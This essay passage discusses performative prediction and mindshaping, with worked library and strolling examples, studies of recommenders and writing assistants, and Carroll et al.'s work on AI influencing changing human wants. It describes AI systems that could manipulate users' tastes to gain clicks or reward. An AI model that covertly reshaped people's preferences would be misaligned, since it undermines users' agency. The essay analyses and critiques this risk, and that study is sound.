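Machines also influence people. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates an applicant is likely to default and charges him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. People's attributions to each other can be self-fulfilling in the same way, but a bank can apply one model to every applicant at once.

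Suppose that every Friday a website forecasts the share of villagers who will go to the library on Saturday. Some villagers go because they expect others to be there, so the share who go is 0.3 plus half the forecast.

| Forecast | Share who go |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

If the website starts with a forecast of 0 and each week publishes the previous week's result, its forecasts move down the table towards 0.60. They stop changing there because a forecast of 0.60 produces exactly the result it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, meaning a model that would not change if it were retrained on the data it helped to create. The forecast of 0.60 is accurate, although only 0.30 would have gone if the website had forecast 0.

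An accurate forecast nearly always exists, even when the forecast affects the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts an argument from the 1950s that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast comes exactly true. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must cross or touch the diagonal where the two are equal.

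The curve may meet the diagonal more than once. Suppose hardly anybody wants to stroll alone, and the share who stroll is 3*f*² − 2*f*³, where *f* is the forecast. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true. A website that starts at 0.4 and updates its forecast every week to match the share who strolled will drift down to 0, and one that starts at 0.6 will rise to 1. Two websites with nearly the same first guess could therefore both become accurate, one in a village where nobody strolls and the other in a village where everybody does. Lewis's conventions are arbitrary in the same way, because a different convention could also have sustained itself.

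The library figures could also come from a village where a forecast of 0.60 has no effect. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a model in which the forecast pulls the outcome away from what it would otherwise have been and towards itself. If 60 per cent of villagers would have gone to the library anyway, and the outcome moves halfway to the forecast, the share who go is again 0.3 plus half the forecast. A forecast of 0.60 then does not change the share who go. If the same formula holds but only 30 per cent would have gone without a forecast, a forecast of 0.60 doubles the number. The website's records would be identical in both villages, so the website would have to leave some people without a forecast to find out which village it was in.

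*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that both influence outcomes and pass strict tests of accuracy, but notes that these predictions are not always desirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors, who predict illness partly to prevent it and so sometimes want their predictions to fail. Predicting accurately and influencing outcomes for the better can therefore be different aims.

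### Do recommenders make people easier to predict?

Now suppose the website earns money by guessing what each villager will do. If it forecasts 0.60 and guesses "library" for everyone, it is right 60 per cent of the time. If it forecasts 1, 80 per cent go, and the same guess is right 80 per cent of the time. The second forecast is false, but it makes the villagers more alike and therefore easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that, in general, a stable point can be arbitrarily worse for the forecaster than the best available model when the model's effect on people is counted.

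The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender system that maximises clicks can get more of them by changing its users' tastes to make them more predictable. The system has this incentive only if it can change tastes and its training rewards it for clicks that come long after a recommendation. A system that only picks the item a user is most likely to click next has no such incentive, though it may narrow people's tastes by accident.

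The evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues found in 2020 that Spotify users who relied more on algorithmic recommendations listened to a narrower range of music, and that users whose listening became more varied did so by relying on recommendations less. But people with narrow tastes may simply like recommendations more. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site that imitated YouTube, and slanted the recommendations. The slant had only limited effects on political opinions, but the exposure was short. Neither result settles Russell's claim, because users can become more predictable without changing their politics, and can have narrow tastes that didn't come from a recommendation system.

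Writing assistants have a more direct way of making people alike, since they supply the words. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics from their own cultures, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western styles of writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that stories written with ideas from a language model were rated better but were more similar to one another. Assistants can also shift people's views. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

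Such effects may be small or short-lived for any one writer. But one assistant with millions of users comes much closer to pushing them all the same way than teachers do, since each teacher forms separate opinions of their pupils. These studies mostly measured style and stated opinion, however, and a person can accept a suggested phrase without acquiring a goal.

### When the machine can change what people want

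*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the usual models of machine decisions to cases in which people's wants change and the machine can influence those wants. The value of an event can then depend on whether it is judged by the person's earlier or later wants.

Suppose the villager has an assistant that can take him strolling where the neighbours won't see. He values each stroll at 3 and each library visit at 2, but after ten visits he will come to value the library at 3.5. The assistant should take him strolling if it goes by his present values, and to the library if it goes by the values he would end up with. If it adds up the value he places on each outing at the time, the library falls 10 behind over the first ten visits, then gains 0.5 with each further visit, and so pulls ahead after the thirtieth. An assistant that counts this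 way and plans more than thirty outings ahead will therefore take him to the library, which changes what he wants.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods may systematically reward this kind of questionable influence. They compare eight notions of what it means for a machine to serve a person whose wants change, and find that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. For example, an assistant that refused to influence anyone's tastes could hardly recommend a book.

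Will did something similar when he gave Ron a plane and praised his efforts. Many people would accept this from a father but not from an assistant, and the arithmetic cannot explain why. Part of the reason may be that Will also had to live with the result and Ron could argue with him about it.

### Could a machine become a member?

If people can shape machines, perhaps they could shape one into a full participant. Dorsch (2025), in *Mindshaping and AI*, considers a social robot that learns to represent mental states, adjusts to changing norms, and eventually reads its own mind and uses what it finds to regulate itself. Such a robot might meet criteria for moral and legal personhood. Dorsch advises against trying to build one because it would need care, which would take resources from the humans, animals and environment to which people already have duties.

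The conclusion depends on how much care the robot would need, which nobody knows. It is also uncertain whether a robot that regulated its behaviour by norms would know itself or care about anything. The distinction between conforming and internalising also applies to robots, but it is harder to test because a robot's developers choose how it behaves both in public and when it seems to be alone. A society could also make a machine answerable for some things, such as contracts, without deciding whether it is a person, as societies already do with companies.

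*The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping* (Zawidzki and Tison, 2025) includes Dorsch's chapter and one by Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini on a dilemma about AI emotion recognition, which infers feelings from faces, voices or behaviour. *From knowing too little to knowing too much* (Farina) describes two dangers that can be used to construct such a dilemma. A system that knows too little will judge people unreliably, while one that knows enough to predict their emotions accurately makes it possible to manipulate them and restrict their agency. Technical progress may remove the first danger, but it makes the second worse. *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (Prégent, 2026) likewise argues that even an ideal system would carry risks, and defends the social value of emotional expressions.

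Mindshaping connects the two dangers. Suppose a call centre uses software that recognises friendliness only in a bright, rising tone of voice. At first it misjudges many friendly people. After a year, all the staff who want a good rating have learned the tone, and the software appears to be accurate although nobody has improved it. The result is something like a stable point, where friendly staff signal in a way the software can read, unfriendly staff adopt the same tone, and the software can no longer tell them apart.

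### Taking part legitimately

McGeer's chess player learns from correction and corrects others where appropriate. To take part on similar terms, a machine would first have to tell people what it attributes to them. The villager can tell a neighbour that he would rather stroll, but he cannot dispute a score that he never sees and that only affects which events appear on his screen.

He must also be able to reject the attribution easily, and his answer must change how the machine treats him. He never denies it to the neighbours because they would accept his denial and then ask what he was up to. An applicant who disputes a bank's estimate but still pays the higher rate is no better off. And if a machine treats every denial as more behaviour to explain, perhaps as embarrassment, nothing people say can count as evidence against its attributions.

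But accepting whatever people say about themselves would also be a mistake. The depressed woman would agree with a machine that called her lazy, and it would then repeat her family's description with her apparent consent. The machine would do better to act on what she says while treating the description as possibly wrong. For instance, it could show her the unsent applications that seem to contradict it. It should be most tentative with people who are unsure what they want, since a confident description tends to change them most. This conflicts with the commercial appeal of an assistant that sounds sure.

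A machine's developers also need to know how much it influences people, and they cannot learn this from its accuracy. They could withhold its predictions from some people at random and compare how the two groups behave. If 60 per cent of the villagers who see no forecast still go to the library, the forecast of 0.60 did not change attendance. If only 30 per cent do, the forecast has been raising it. Even then, somebody has to decide whether the villagers mind being influenced, and it should not be the website's owners.

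A machine can also legitimately correct a person. The man who has decided to stop smoking may ask an assistant to remind him of his decision when he reaches for a cigarette, much as he asks his friends not to give him cigarettes. He has chosen the standard and can withdraw the request. A health insurer that sent him the same reminder unasked, and raised his premium when he ignored it, would be enforcing a standard he had no part in setting.
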